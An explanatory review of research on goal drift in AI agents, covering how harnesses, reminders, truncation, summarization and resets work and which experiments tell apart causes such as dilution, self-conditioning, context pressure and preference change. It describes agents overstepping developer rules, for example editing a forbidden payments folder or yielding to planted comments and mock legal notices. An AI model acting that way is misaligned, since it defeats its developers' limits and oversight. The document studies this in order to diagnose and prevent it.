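# Goal reminders, context resets and summarization as tests of why AI agents drift

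## What agent drift is and what reminders, resets and summaries change

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running programs and editing files, rather than only answering questions. An agent drifts when its behaviour increasingly departs from the goal or rules that its user or developer gave it at the start. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gives the simple example of a coding agent that may change only certain files, keeps to them at first, and later starts changing files in forbidden directories. Developers usually respond by repeating the goal, by cutting or summarizing the record of the work, or by starting again with a fresh copy of the model. Each remedy changes something different, so an agent's response to one is evidence about why it drifted.

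### How an agent works

An agent runs on a model that reads text and produces more text. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a given text, and they do not change while the agent works. The model also keeps no memory between outputs, so anything that is to influence its next output must be in the context, which is all the text it reads before producing that output. The context includes instructions, past messages, the results of the agent's actions and the model's earlier replies.

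A second, ordinary program called the harness surrounds the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLMs are large language models) in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, and the harness runs that loop. It sends the context to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that displays a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the context and sends everything to the model again.

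One pass through this cycle is a step. A single user request can lead to hundreds of steps, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With each request to the model, the Codex harness resends the whole conversation unchanged and adds new text at the end.

The history is the part of the context that has built up since the task began. It comes after the system prompt, where the developer sets out the agent's role, its rules and often its goal. The user's words can be a very small part of the context even before work starts. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) intercepted the first request that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sent to its model after a user typed one short sentence. That sentence made up 0.03% of the request, and most of the rest was instructions and tool descriptions.

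Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text per request, and an agent's history may eventually exceed it. Anthropic says the window is one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for its current models. Before the window fills, the harness has to select which parts of the history to keep.

Apart from chance, an agent at step 80 differs from the same agent at step 1 only in the text the model reads and the state of the files and accounts it has been working on. Drift must therefore come from a change in one of these, which may bring out a disposition already present in the weights.

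### An example, and what does not count as drift

Suppose an online shop wants to replace outdated date-handling code throughout its software. The system prompt gives a coding agent this task and tells it not to edit anything in the `payments` folder. The agent stays out of the folder for 60 steps. At step 61 a test fails because a file in `payments` still uses the old date format, and the agent changes one line there. By step 80 it has rewritten three files in the folder and is opening a fourth.

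Drift is a trend, and researchers need many steps and many runs to see one. If the agent had run a search-and-replace command at step 30 that happened to change files in every folder, then left `payments` alone for the next fifty steps, that would be a single mistake. Arike and colleagues placed agents in a stock-trading simulation and measured what share of the available budget each invested in line with its goal. Their drift score is the share in a baseline run without pressure minus the share under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. The models they tested are now old. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents mostly held to their goal in a similar simulation, even under pressure, so a long task does not by itself produce drift.

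Lack of ability is harder to separate from drift. An agent that cannot tell which files belong to `payments` would break the rule at step 1 as readily as at step 80, so a test needs a clean baseline, the same model's behaviour on the same item without the history. A rising rate of violations does not rule out lack of ability. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row under a rule in the system prompt, with ten runs per condition. In one condition, two of the three models broke the rule increasingly often, although the code contained no arguments against it. A separate model that checked only for violations the agent had explicitly planned did not confirm this increase, and Saebo and colleagues suspect failures of ability. The distinction is blurry in any case, because a model that follows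 a rule in a short context but not in a long one also lacks an ability. Its failure still counts as drift because its departure from the rule grows with the history.

What looks like drift can also be plain obedience. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks the sources of instructions. Developers outrank users, a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level, and tool output has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it some. Under this ranking, the same edit to `payments` can be right or wrong. If the user had set the rule and wrote at step 50 that the agent could now fix that folder too, the edit at step 61 would be obedience. If the developer had set the rule, the user could not lift it. A comment in a source file that the folder is open to everyone would not lift the rule either, because the agent reads the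 comment as tool output.

Saebo and colleagues used comments of this sort to pressure their agents, up to a mock notice about privacy law. Such notices are awkward cases, because a careful employee who found one contradicting a standing instruction would probably stop and ask. An agent that silently follows the notice has still departed from its rule, even if the choice is defensible.

Other writers define drift differently. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use "constraint drift" to mean that a safety rule has stopped governing actions, even if its wording is still in the prompt. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, uses "drift" for almost any decline in a group of agents over time, including poor coordination. The rates of drift in that paper come from simulated workflows, so they can't be used to estimate how often real agents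 drift.

### What each remedy alters

The table shows the context in the running example just before step 81, first without any remedy and then after each one.

| Remedy | What the model reads before step 81 | Trace of its own edits in `payments` |
|---|---|---|
| None | System prompt with the rule; steps 1 to 80 | Complete |
| Reminder | The same, followed by a new message: "Do not edit anything in `payments`" | Complete |
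| Truncation (oldest steps) | System prompt with the rule; steps 41 to 80, word for word | Complete |
| Summarization | System prompt with the rule; a short text such as "Shop pages converted. Three files in `payments` converted, five to go" | Present, as progress |
| Reset | System prompt with the rule | None |

A reminder repeats the rule later in the context without removing anything that came before. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that inserts short messages just before points where the agent tends to go wrong, such as when it is about to declare a job finished while an item on its to-do list is still open. The developers labelled these messages as coming from the user because, in early trials, the agent complied noticeably less when they carried the system label. The effect of a reminder can therefore depend on its label and position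 as well as its wording. Adding text at the end, rather than editing the original rule, also lets the provider reuse earlier computation, which is possible only as long as the beginning of the context stays identical. For this reason, according to Bolin, Codex announces changed settings in a new message where possible. A verbal reset, a message asking the model to ignore everything above, also adds text without removing any.

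Truncation removes part of the history and keeps the rest word for word, so its effect depends heavily on which part is removed. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, OpenAI cuts it in a way that favours the newest and most relevant material. In the example, this would keep the steps where the agent was breaking its rule and discard the steps where it was following the rule. Claude Code's rewind command can do the reverse by going back to an earlier message and dropping everything after it. A milder form of truncation removes only the raw results of old tool calls.

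Summarization, which engineers also call compaction, replaces the history with a shorter text, usually one the model writes itself. The rule can disappear or change meaning in the process. Li and colleagues give the example of "do not delete outside auth" (`auth` being a folder) turning into "clean up irrelevant files". In the table, the rule survives because it is in the system prompt, but the summary describes the forbidden edits as work in progress, so the model reads both the rule and a plan that contradicts it.

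If the rule had been in an early message instead, it might be gone altogether. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation. Rules that Claude Code loads only when the agent accesses a certain folder are also part of the history, so Anthropic advises developers to move them to the project's main instruction file if they must persist. Researchers cannot always check what a summary has kept; Codex, for example, now receives its compacted history partly in encrypted form.

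A reset starts a fresh instance of the same model with the goal but without the history. Because the weights never changed, this returns the model exactly to its starting point if the context is also the same. In everyday products, the context often differs. For example, a new Claude Code session begins without the earlier conversation, but by default it loads the opening part of a file of notes that Claude saved while working. If the agent had written "`payments` needs converting too" there, the new instance would start with the drifted plan in its context.

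None of the four operations changes the model's weights or undoes what the agent has already done, such as sending an email. In every row of the table, `payments` contains the same three altered files. In Claude Code, a user can restore the conversation while keeping the current code, as Anthropic explains, or restore the files while keeping the conversation. Its snapshots miss most changes the agent makes through shell commands and cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases.

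An agent can therefore keep drifting after a reset because of the files left behind, so continued drift doesn't show that the cause lies deep in the model. In the example, the fresh copy finds a folder half converted to the new date format, with tests failing, which the original agent didn't face at step 1. It might finish the conversion simply because the code looks unfinished.

### Using a remedy as an experiment

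If an agent leaves `payments` alone after a developer types a reminder, the reminder may have worked, or the agent may have been about to move on anyway. To find out, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without the reminder. This is unusually easy with software agents, because anyone who holds the context can copy it. The researcher can stop the run at step 80, copy the context and the files, add the reminder to only one copy, and let both continue. Claude Code's fork command already copies a conversation this way and leaves the original untouched. Each branch also needs its own copy of the files, or one agent's edits will show up in the other's work.

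*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to check summaries. The agent keeps working with its full history while another process writes the summary, so its next few steps show what it would have done without summarization.

Many comparisons start from the beginning of the task instead. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, ran a small coding model twice on each of 200 tasks, once with reminders and once without, and found fewer errors of every kind in the runs with reminders. This is good evidence that reminders help that model on average, but it doesn't show that a reminder brings an agent back after it has drifted. The two runs had separate histories from the first step, so the reminded agent may never have drifted.

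The two arms should differ only in the treatment, whatever their starting point. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a program monitors the agent in both arms but adds its messages to the history in only one, so monitoring alone cannot explain a difference between them.

One pair of copies is not enough to test a reminder, because models choose their words partly at random and two runs from an identical context can diverge. If 80% of copies keep editing `payments` with or without the reminder, then in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2) the untreated copy will continue and the reminded one will stop, making a useless reminder look effective.

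Twenty copies in each arm give a more reliable comparison. Suppose 16 untreated copies and 5 reminded ones keep editing the folder. Suppose also that 2 of 20 fresh agents edit it when given the same failing test as their first job, with the original files and no history. This clean baseline shows that some violations are unrelated to drift. The history accounts for 14 of the 16 violations among untreated copies, and the reminder prevents 11 of those 14.

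Such a result would not explain why the reminder worked, or why it failed in the other three copies. The goal may have lost influence among eighty steps of other text, or the agent may have been continuing the pattern of its own last twenty steps, and a reminder could help in either case. To separate these explanations, a researcher also has to run other branches from step 80, such as one that removes only the forbidden edits from the history.

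## What each explanation of drift predicts

The coding agent in the running example may be editing `payments` for several reasons. The rule may have lost influence over the agent or dropped out of the context. The agent may be continuing a pattern set by its own earlier edits, or giving way to arguments it has read. It may have come to favour a different goal. Each explanation calls for a different repair and predicts different responses when a researcher changes the context.

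### Five explanations

Dilution means that the goal is still in the context but has less influence as other text accumulates. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on controlling how strongly a model follows an instruction, attributes this to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier parts of its context. On this account, attention to an instruction given once decays as the exchange gets longer. Arike and colleagues tested a similar explanation, in which drift depends on the distance between the system prompt and the current output. In both versions the content of the intervening text is irrelevant, so eighty steps of weather reports should cause as much drift as eighty steps of forbidden edits.

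Instruction loss means that the goal or rule is no longer in the context, usually because the harness cut or summarized the message that contained it. The effect may be delayed, because an agent that has followed a rule for sixty steps may keep following it out of habit after the rule is gone.

That habit is a benign form of self-conditioning, a model's tendency to continue the pattern of its own earlier actions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this tendency comes from training. Models learn largely by predicting the most likely next token, and another error is a likely continuation of a text full of errors. Self-conditioning can explain why a departure grows but not how it began, since at step 60 the history contained no forbidden edits to continue.

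Context pressure, meaning messages from users or the environment that push the agent away from its goal, could cause that first step. In the stock-trading simulation of Arike and colleagues, these messages were emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news of successful competitors, never direct orders to change the goal. They worked best when they presented the departure as helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers train models to have. After the agent first acts off-goal, its history contains both the messages and its own action, so it is hard to tell which is causing further drift.

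Preference change means the agent now favours another goal even when the original is plainly stated and the off-goal history is gone. This is the most worrying explanation, because managing the context would not fix it. It is also hard to reconcile with weights that stay fixed during a run, since something outside the history, such as a file of notes or further training, would have to carry the new preference.

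### The predicted responses

Each entry in the table is the predicted result of making one change to the context at step 80, assuming that drift has only one cause. "Filler" is irrelevant text of the same length as the history it replaces.

| Explanation | Reminder | Neutral filler | Healed history | Reset with the goal restated | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Drift stops, at least for a while | Drift remains | Drift remains | Drift stops | Drift lessens, because the context is shorter |
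| Instruction loss | Drift stops | Drift remains; the goal is still missing | Drift remains | Drift stops | Drift stops only if the summary restates the goal |
| Self-conditioning | Little change, unless the reminder is emphatic | Drift stops | Drift stops | Drift stops | Depends on whether the summary keeps the off-goal steps |
| Context pressure | Little change, unless the reminder is emphatic | Drift stops | Drift remains; the arguments are still there | Drift stops | Depends on whether the summary keeps the arguments |
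| Preference change | Little change, unless the reminder is emphatic | Drift remains | Drift remains | Drift remains | Drift remains |

A verbal reset counts as a reminder. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) bases its protocol on the difference between asking a model to ignore a false claim and deleting the claim.

The filler column matters because length and content usually grow together. In the dialogues in *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), users revised their requests, and adding more outdated information also raised the average length from 13.2 to 37.1 turns. A worse score could have come from the outdated information or from the extra length. To separate the two, the paper used a control conversation with the same number of turns, messages of similar length and no change of mind.

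The predictions for a healed history are the least secure. When Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's record with one free of errors, they attributed any remaining decline to length. But an error-free record also gives the model a long run of good examples, and a model that continues patterns will continue those too. Arike and colleagues suspect that some of their agents resisted pressure this way, by repeating their own early responses. A healed history might therefore improve a diluted agent, or one under pressure, and make self-conditioning look like a bigger cause than it was. Comparing it with neutral filler gives some protection, since filler contains no relevant pattern, good or bad, for the agent to continue.

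### An illustrative model

A little arithmetic shows how easily different causes produce the same result. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers:

log-odds of an on-goal action = G − H − S

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of an on-goal action divided by the chance of an off-goal one. A value of 0 means a 50% chance of an on-goal action, and a value of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, or a 95% chance. G is the goal's influence. H is the influence of everything in the history that favours off-goal action, whether the agent's own edits or other people's arguments. S is any shift in the agent's preferences.

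At step 1, G is 3 and the other two are 0, so the agent stays out of `payments` 95% of the time. Each of the five causes can bring the total down to 0. Dilution and instruction loss do this by reducing G from 3 to 0, self-conditioning and context pressure by raising H to 3, and preference change by raising S to 3. In all five cases the agent then stays out of the folder only half the time, so watching its behavior wouldn't show which cause was responsible.

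We next apply two kinds of reminder and a reset. A plain reminder only restores any influence the goal has lost. An emphatic reminder also adds 2 to the goal's influence. The reset removes the history and restates the goal as it was at step 1.

| Agent | Untreated | Plain reminder | Emphatic reminder | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diluted | 50% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Instruction lost | 50% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
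| Self-conditioned | 50% | 50% | 88% | 95% |
| Under pressure | 50% | 50% | 88% | 95% |
| Preference changed | 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% |

Among the agents that still have the goal in their context, the plain reminder restores only the diluted agent. The emphatic reminder raises both the self-conditioned agent and the preference-changed agent to 88%, because the sum for each is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2. The bad examples and the new preference remain, so the reminder would have to keep outweighing them.

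Some evidence supports adding influences up in log-odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model's behaviour as the result of a starting belief plus evidence from the context. They gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, up to 128 sample answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question as that persona would. They also pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from the persona, which in their account changes the starting belief. The two effects added up in log-odds, and the researchers' predictions on held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Each additional example had less effect than the one before. But answering yes-or-no questions about personality is very different from choosing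 the next action in a codebase, as an agent does.

Steady pressure can look like sudden collapse. If an agent's log-odds of following its goal start at 6, losing 3 lowers the probability from 99.8% to 95%, which hardly anyone would notice. Losing another 3 lowers it from 95% to 50%. So a sharp break at step 61 doesn't prove that anything unusual happened at that step.

An additive account may also be too simple. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when a model receives evidence for one answer, its final log-odds equal its original margin times a factor, plus the new evidence. The factor varies with the model and the subject. New text can then scale an existing leaning up or down as well as add to it.

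### Why a successful remedy does not identify the cause

In the table above, a reminder raises the rate of good behaviour from 50% to 88% in the three agents that had not lost sight of their goal, so a developer who sees this jump may wrongly conclude that the agent had. The diluted agent reaches 99%, but with twenty copies in each arm, that means all twenty stay out of the folder instead of seventeen or eighteen, a difference that chance could easily produce.

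*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in its conversations settled around a stable level instead of growing without limit, and that reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced it. The paper's theory describes drift as an equilibrium that interventions can shift. This is useful to anyone deciding whether to send reminders, but it does not show why agents drift, because the equilibrium would shift in the same direction whether a reminder restored the goal, outweighed a pattern or outweighed a preference.

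Resets have a similar weakness, because the agent returns to 95% whether it drifted through dilution, self-conditioning, pressure or the loss of its instruction. A successful reset therefore counts against preference change but doesn't distinguish among the other four explanations. A failed reset is more informative, provided that the fresh copy did not inherit notes or half-finished files and that the task was within its ability.

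### The smallest set of tests

If exactly one cause is at work and each test gives a clear yes or no, dilution and instruction loss respond the same way to a reminder, filler, a healed history and a reset, so none of these tests can separate them. The researcher has to check whether the goal is in the context. When part of the context is unreadable, the researcher can put the goal back in its original place, which should stop drift caused by instruction loss but not drift caused by dilution.

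Only the healed history separates self-conditioning from context pressure, because it removes the agent's own off-goal actions and keeps the arguments. Drift that survives it could come from dilution, pressure or preference change. One yes-or-no test can't distinguish these three, so two more are needed, and filler and a reset are enough. Drift from pressure disappears under both, drift from dilution survives the filler but not the reset, and drift from preference change survives both.

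Telling the explanations apart therefore requires, at a minimum, inspecting the context and comparing three altered copies of the run with an untouched copy and the clean baseline. The baseline can reveal a lack of ability. It can also reveal a disposition that was present from the start, which would otherwise be mistaken for a changed preference.

In principle, a reminder could replace either the filler or the reset in this set. But it would have to restore lost influence and add nothing else, which no one can guarantee in advance. Developers use reminders so often that most researchers will want to test one anyway. A reminder needs its own control because any message from a user interrupts the run and may prompt the agent to reconsider its plan. The control is a placebo message of the same length in the same position. If the reminder is "Do not edit anything in `payments`", the placebo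 might be "The team meeting is on Thursday". The difference between the copy that gets the reminder and the copy that gets the placebo is the part of the effect that depends on the reminder's content.

The placebo should differ from the reminder only in content, so it needs the same label and must be followed by the same text. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long coding sessions, followed each restatement of the goal with the reply "Understood." in the model's own voice. A placebo without that reply would differ from the reminder in more than content, because the reply gives a self-conditioning model a small on-goal pattern to continue. Shnaidman applied the same reasoning to pressure, controlling for the length of the dialogue, repeated confidence and the mere mention of the wrong answer.

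Giving fresh agents the same reminder makes the test more informative. In the illustrative model, the emphatic reminder adds 2 to the log-odds for a fresh agent, 2 for a self-conditioned one and 5 for a diluted one. The diluted agent's extra 3 is the influence that the goal had lost. Percentages obscure this comparison. The fresh agent goes from 95% to 99% and the self-conditioned one from 50% to 88%, which makes the reminder appear to act specifically against drift even though the change in log-odds is the same. Reliably distinguishing 95% from 99% takes well over two hundred copies of the agent in each arm.

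Even then, the conclusion depends on assuming that influences add up. Suppose that a reminder also halves the agent's existing margin, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* allows. The fresh agent's margin then rises from 3 to 3.5 and the self-conditioned agent's from 0 to 2. The self-conditioned agent gains 1.5 more, although its goal had lost no influence. Filler and healed histories are safer evidence because they change the suspected cause directly.

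Real drift probably has several causes at once, so how much an agent improves after each repair matters more than whether it improves. For example, a weakened goal and the pull of its history might each lower an agent's log-odds of pursuing the goal by 1.5. Repairing the history raises the agent's chance of pursuing the goal from 50% to 82%, and then restoring the goal raises it to 95%. In percentage points, the history seems to matter more than twice as much as the goal. If the goal is restored first, the goal seems to matter more, although the two contributions are equal. Studies that divide drift among causes should therefore compare log-odds, or at least report results for every combination of repairs.

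### When the goal was unclear

A goal can also be ambiguous, and the agent may have followed a reading its developer did not intend. This possibility competes with all five explanations, because a reminder that clarifies the goal may work even if the goal's influence on the agent had not faded.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, for example, some trading agents wrote messages that agreed with their assigned goal but still scored above zero for drift. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suspected that the prompt was unclear, so they compared it with a version that explicitly required agents to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal perfectly with the original prompt but did so consistently with the clearer one. Most other models changed little. The researchers suggest that the model may have been uncertain about the goal, or may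 have interpreted it in a way that favored what it already preferred. If the second explanation is right, the ambiguity let the model act on an existing preference, and clarifying the goal would hide that preference without removing it.

The stronger goal prompt that Arike and colleagues tested raises the same difficulty. It told agents that profit was their "one and only goal", that they should spend 100% of the quarterly budget on it, and that they should completely ignore emissions. This prompt reduced drift significantly in every comparison. But it repeated the goal, emphasized it, and settled a conflict that the original wording had left open, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these changes reduced drift.

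A clean baseline may miss ambiguity that becomes relevant only late in a task. An agent doesn't have to decide whether to sell existing stocks until it owns some, and "do not edit anything in `payments`" is clear until the agent reaches a folder called `tests/payments`. The fresh agents in the baseline must therefore face the same decision as the drifted agent.

Comparing a reminder that repeats the original wording with one that clarifies it can help test whether ambiguity causes drift. If only the clarified reminder works, ambiguity is a plausible cause, although clearer instructions are usually more forceful too. The effect of ContextEcho's verbatim restatement faded over later messages, while that of an instruction with a short demonstration lasted. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested different kinds of reminder in simulated conversations where a model had to stay in character.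 Repeating the whole persona or asking the model to reflect slowed the decline by 22–38%, while instructions about specific behaviour slowed it by 87%.

### The same problem in people who save

Economists faced this identification problem long before language models existed. When people plan to save but spend the money instead, economists have to determine whether they changed their minds or forgot.

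In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) showed how a person can abandon a plan without forgetting anything. He imagined someone who chooses the spending plan that looks best today and may reconsider it later. If the weight this person gives to a future pleasure depends on how far away it is, that weight changes as the date approaches. A plan that was best in January may then no longer be best in June, even if everything has turned out as expected. Only someone who discounts the future at a constant rate is sure to keep to the original plan.

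Strotz's planner would learn nothing new from a reminder. Strotz proposed that such a person either plan only what the later self will carry out or remove the later choice, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. For the coding agent, removing the choice would mean withdrawing its permission to write to `payments`. This would stop the edits under all five explanations, so it is a good safeguard but cannot show which explanation is correct.

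Karlan, McConnell and colleagues (2010), in *Getting to the Top of Mind*, proposed instead that people save too little because their attention is limited. In their theory, people overlook irregular future expenses such as school fees, and a reminder makes them more likely to take these into account. If lack of self-control were the only cause, a reminder should have no effect. To test this, three banks in Bolivia, Peru and the Philippines randomly chose which of their new savings customers would receive monthly reminders. Reminded customers saved about 6% more, though this estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They were also 3 percentage points more likely to reach their savings target.

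The Peruvian bank also varied what its letters said. Letters that named the customer's own savings goal raised savings by 16% compared with no letter, while letters that did not name it had no detectable effect. If customers had saved more only because they trusted a bank that wrote to them, or because the bank seemed to think saving was important, both kinds of letter should have raised savings.

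These results count against a pure self-control account in which people remember everything, but they do not show that preferences were stable. Karlan and colleagues acknowledge that people might be impatient only at some moments, and that reminders would produce much the same behaviour if they made those moments rarer. In the Philippines, reminders seemed to help most among customers who preferred 200 pesos now to 300 in a month but would wait the extra month if both payments were six months away. That reversal is the standard sign of unstable preferences, but Karlan and colleagues show that someone with stable preferences could make the same choices if they were unable to borrow and had overlooked future bills. Similarly, an AI agent that is not attending to its goal can appear to prefer something else.

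In Bolivia, reminders raised savings only if they mentioned the account's financial rewards, so the content mattered there too. The later journal version of *Getting to the Top of Mind* says that the results "do not map neatly into existing models".

Forgetting and impatience can reinforce each other. Ericson (2017), in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, models people who may put a task off and may then forget it. This combination can explain why reminders sometimes have large effects, so a large effect is not evidence against procrastination. Ericson also calculates that economists who assume perfect memory will misjudge how strongly people favour the present, because forgetting lowers the number who finish a task at the deadline. Researchers who assumed that an agent's goal always kept its full influence would make the same mistake and count dilution as a change of preference.

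An agent at steps 1 and 80 differs from Strotz's planner in January and June, whose successive "selves" he describes, in the respect that matters most to his theory. The planner's later self wants something different simply because the date has moved, even with memory intact. Nothing comparable happens to the agent, whose weights stay fixed. A researcher can also return the agent to step 1, whereas nobody can return the planner to January with the intervening months erased. The goal's authority differs too. A saver abandons their own plan, and their later self may have as good a claim to decide as the earlier one. The developer's rule about `payments`, however, still applies even if the agent at step 80 would choose otherwise.

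## Experiments that add filler or repeat the goal

Dilution, the idea that a goal loses influence as the context fills with other text, is the easiest explanation of drift to test because researchers only have to add text. If it is right, adding filler should cause drift and repeating the goal should stop it. In experiments so far, filler has mostly had small effects. Reminders usually help, but much of the benefit seems to come from something other than restoring the goal's influence.

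Padding might matter because a model's attention weights always add up to one, so each new token takes some attention from the earlier ones. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token rule would receive 4% of it in a context of 2,500 tokens and 0.8% in one of 12,500. Real models attend very unevenly, though, and may keep attending to a rule however much text surrounds it.

### Padding a debugging session

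Arike and colleagues used filler in their trading simulation, but Gamage (2026) ran a larger test. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* describes how twelve models were put through a scripted conversation about a faulty web application. At turn 2 the user told the model to read a policy file containing eight formatting rules. Three rules required every reply to include an opening "STATUS:", an incident number and a closing tag. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". At one of six points between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a long summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary for violations. The experiment had 4,416 trials.

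In one arm the model had only the three tools it needed. A second arm added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens of text. A third instead added 20 descriptions of monitoring probes, which had the same structure and slightly more text but contained nothing about cloud operations.

Without added tools, the share of Mistral Large 3's summaries with no bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25. Every summary still had the incident number, and at least 93% met each of the other two requirements. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but the bullet-point rule accounts for most of the decay. Compliance with the rule against code blocks also fell as the conversation grew, from 100% to 53%. Mistral followed each of the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of summaries.

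In Qwen 3.5, compliance with the rule against bullet points fell from 60% to 10%, while compliance with the other four prohibitions never dropped below 90%. Qwen also left out the required closing tag more than half the time at every length. Gemma 4 broke no rules without added tools. These differences suggest that compliance depends on how strongly the model is inclined to do what the rule forbids, and a model writing a long technical summary is likely to use bullet points.

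The history also helped the model keep using the required phrases, because a model that has written "STATUS:" at the top of every reply has a long pattern to continue. Earlier bullet points would encourage later ones in the same way, as Gamage acknowledges. Only a test with a healed history could separate this self-conditioning from dilution, and the study leaves that test to future work.

The table gives the percentage of summaries without bullet points in the three models that Gamage classes as susceptible.

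| Model and tools | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, none added | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3, 20 cloud tools added | 50 | 53 | 37 | 43 | 33 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.5, none added | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5, 20 cloud tools added | 10 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Nemotron 120B, none added | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
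| Nemotron 120B, 20 cloud tools added | 43 | 37 | 40 | 23 | 33 | 40 |

For Mistral, the extra 10,000 tokens lowered compliance only at turn 5. At turns 10, 13 and 25, compliance was the same with or without them. Compliance still fell as the conversation went on, so something that comes with additional turns probably matters more than the amount of text. The model's own earlier bullet points are an obvious candidate. For Qwen, by contrast, the added tools nearly eliminated compliance from the start.

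The neutral descriptions could show whether length alone did this, but Gamage gave them only to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and the results for those models aren't broken down by rule. In Gemini, the cloud tools raised the share of summaries that broke at least one rule by 12.7 percentage points. The neutral descriptions accounted for 38% of that increase, or about 5 points. In Llama, the cloud tools raised the share by 7.3 points, and the neutral descriptions, which added about 12,000 tokens, accounted for none of it. Yet even without any added tools, Llama's failure rate rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 of ordinary conversation.

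Gamage nevertheless attributes the decay to dilution, partly because token count predicted failures across the whole dataset and turn count did not. But much of the variation in token count came from the added tools, so this correlation may reflect their content. The test could also have missed dilution if it depends on the distance between the rules and the summary rather than on total context length. Providers usually place tool descriptions near the start of the context, so the padding may not have increased that distance.

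Without added tools, all 30 runs at a given length used the same script and canned tool results, with deliberate randomness in the model's word choice switched off. They are close to 30 repetitions of one conversation, so the very small p-values are weak evidence about other conversations. None of the three arms repeated the rules, so the study did not test the abstract's claim that repeating them early enough restores compliance. The recommendation to repeat them follows from the dilution account.

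### Real work and meaningless text

The length-matched control in *When Users Change Their Minds* supports the same conclusion as the neutral tool descriptions. In this control, the user stated the final request in the first turn and then only confirmed it. Scores on most types of task stayed much closer to single-turn scores than to scores from conversations with revisions. School mathematics problems were an exception, because the model committed to an answer too early. Length alone therefore explains little of the drop in scores on most of these tasks.

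*ContextEcho* compared copies of long coding sessions, taken at various points, with meaningless placeholder text of the same length and turn structure. After each, the researchers asked the model five questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Another model scored the answers from 0 (a preference stated outright) to 3 (a typical assistant's disclaimer about having no preferences). These scores measure how the model talks about itself rather than how well it pursues a goal, and an agent that states preferences can still follow the limits of its task.

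The researchers ran one session through 23 models, and 17 of them scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.40 after the real work and 2.23 after the filler. When Claude Sonnet 5 answered across all 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.17 points according to the main judge but 0.04 according to a panel of five, so the overall size of the effect is uncertain. The gap varies widely among newer models, from 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 to 0.01 for GPT-6.

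Dilution explains these results poorly. If it were the cause, filler of equal length would have lowered scores as much as the session did, and the effect would have grown with time. Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a gap of 0.68 after a single step, and over the 57 sessions the gap shrank slightly as work continued. A shuffled session or one from an unrelated project lowered scores about as much as the real one, so the model seems to respond to the general character of coding work.

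One comparison does suggest an effect of length. Real sessions lowered the score by 0.68 points relative to an empty context, but by only 0.20 relative to placeholder text, so meaningless text may have lowered it by nearly half a point by itself. However, length may not be the reason, because pages of mock Latin are strange input for any model, while an empty context is an ordinary fresh chat.

### Reminders to simulated customers

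*Drift No More?* tests reminders in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. One model plays a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and another plays the agent who serves them. The researchers measured drift in the customer, played by one of three older models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2 7B.

At each turn they compared the test model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which received the customer's original goal and the full conversation. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

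D = Σ q(y) × ln[q(y) / p(y)]

Here q(y) is the probability the test model gives to a token y, p(y) is the probability from GPT-4.1, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the test model is evenly split between two tokens and GPT-4.1 favours one of them by 90% to 10%, D is 0.51. A high value means that the model differs from GPT-4.1, but not necessarily that it has abandoned its goal, so the researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model rate each reply from 1 to 5 for its fit with the customer's profile, goal and situation.

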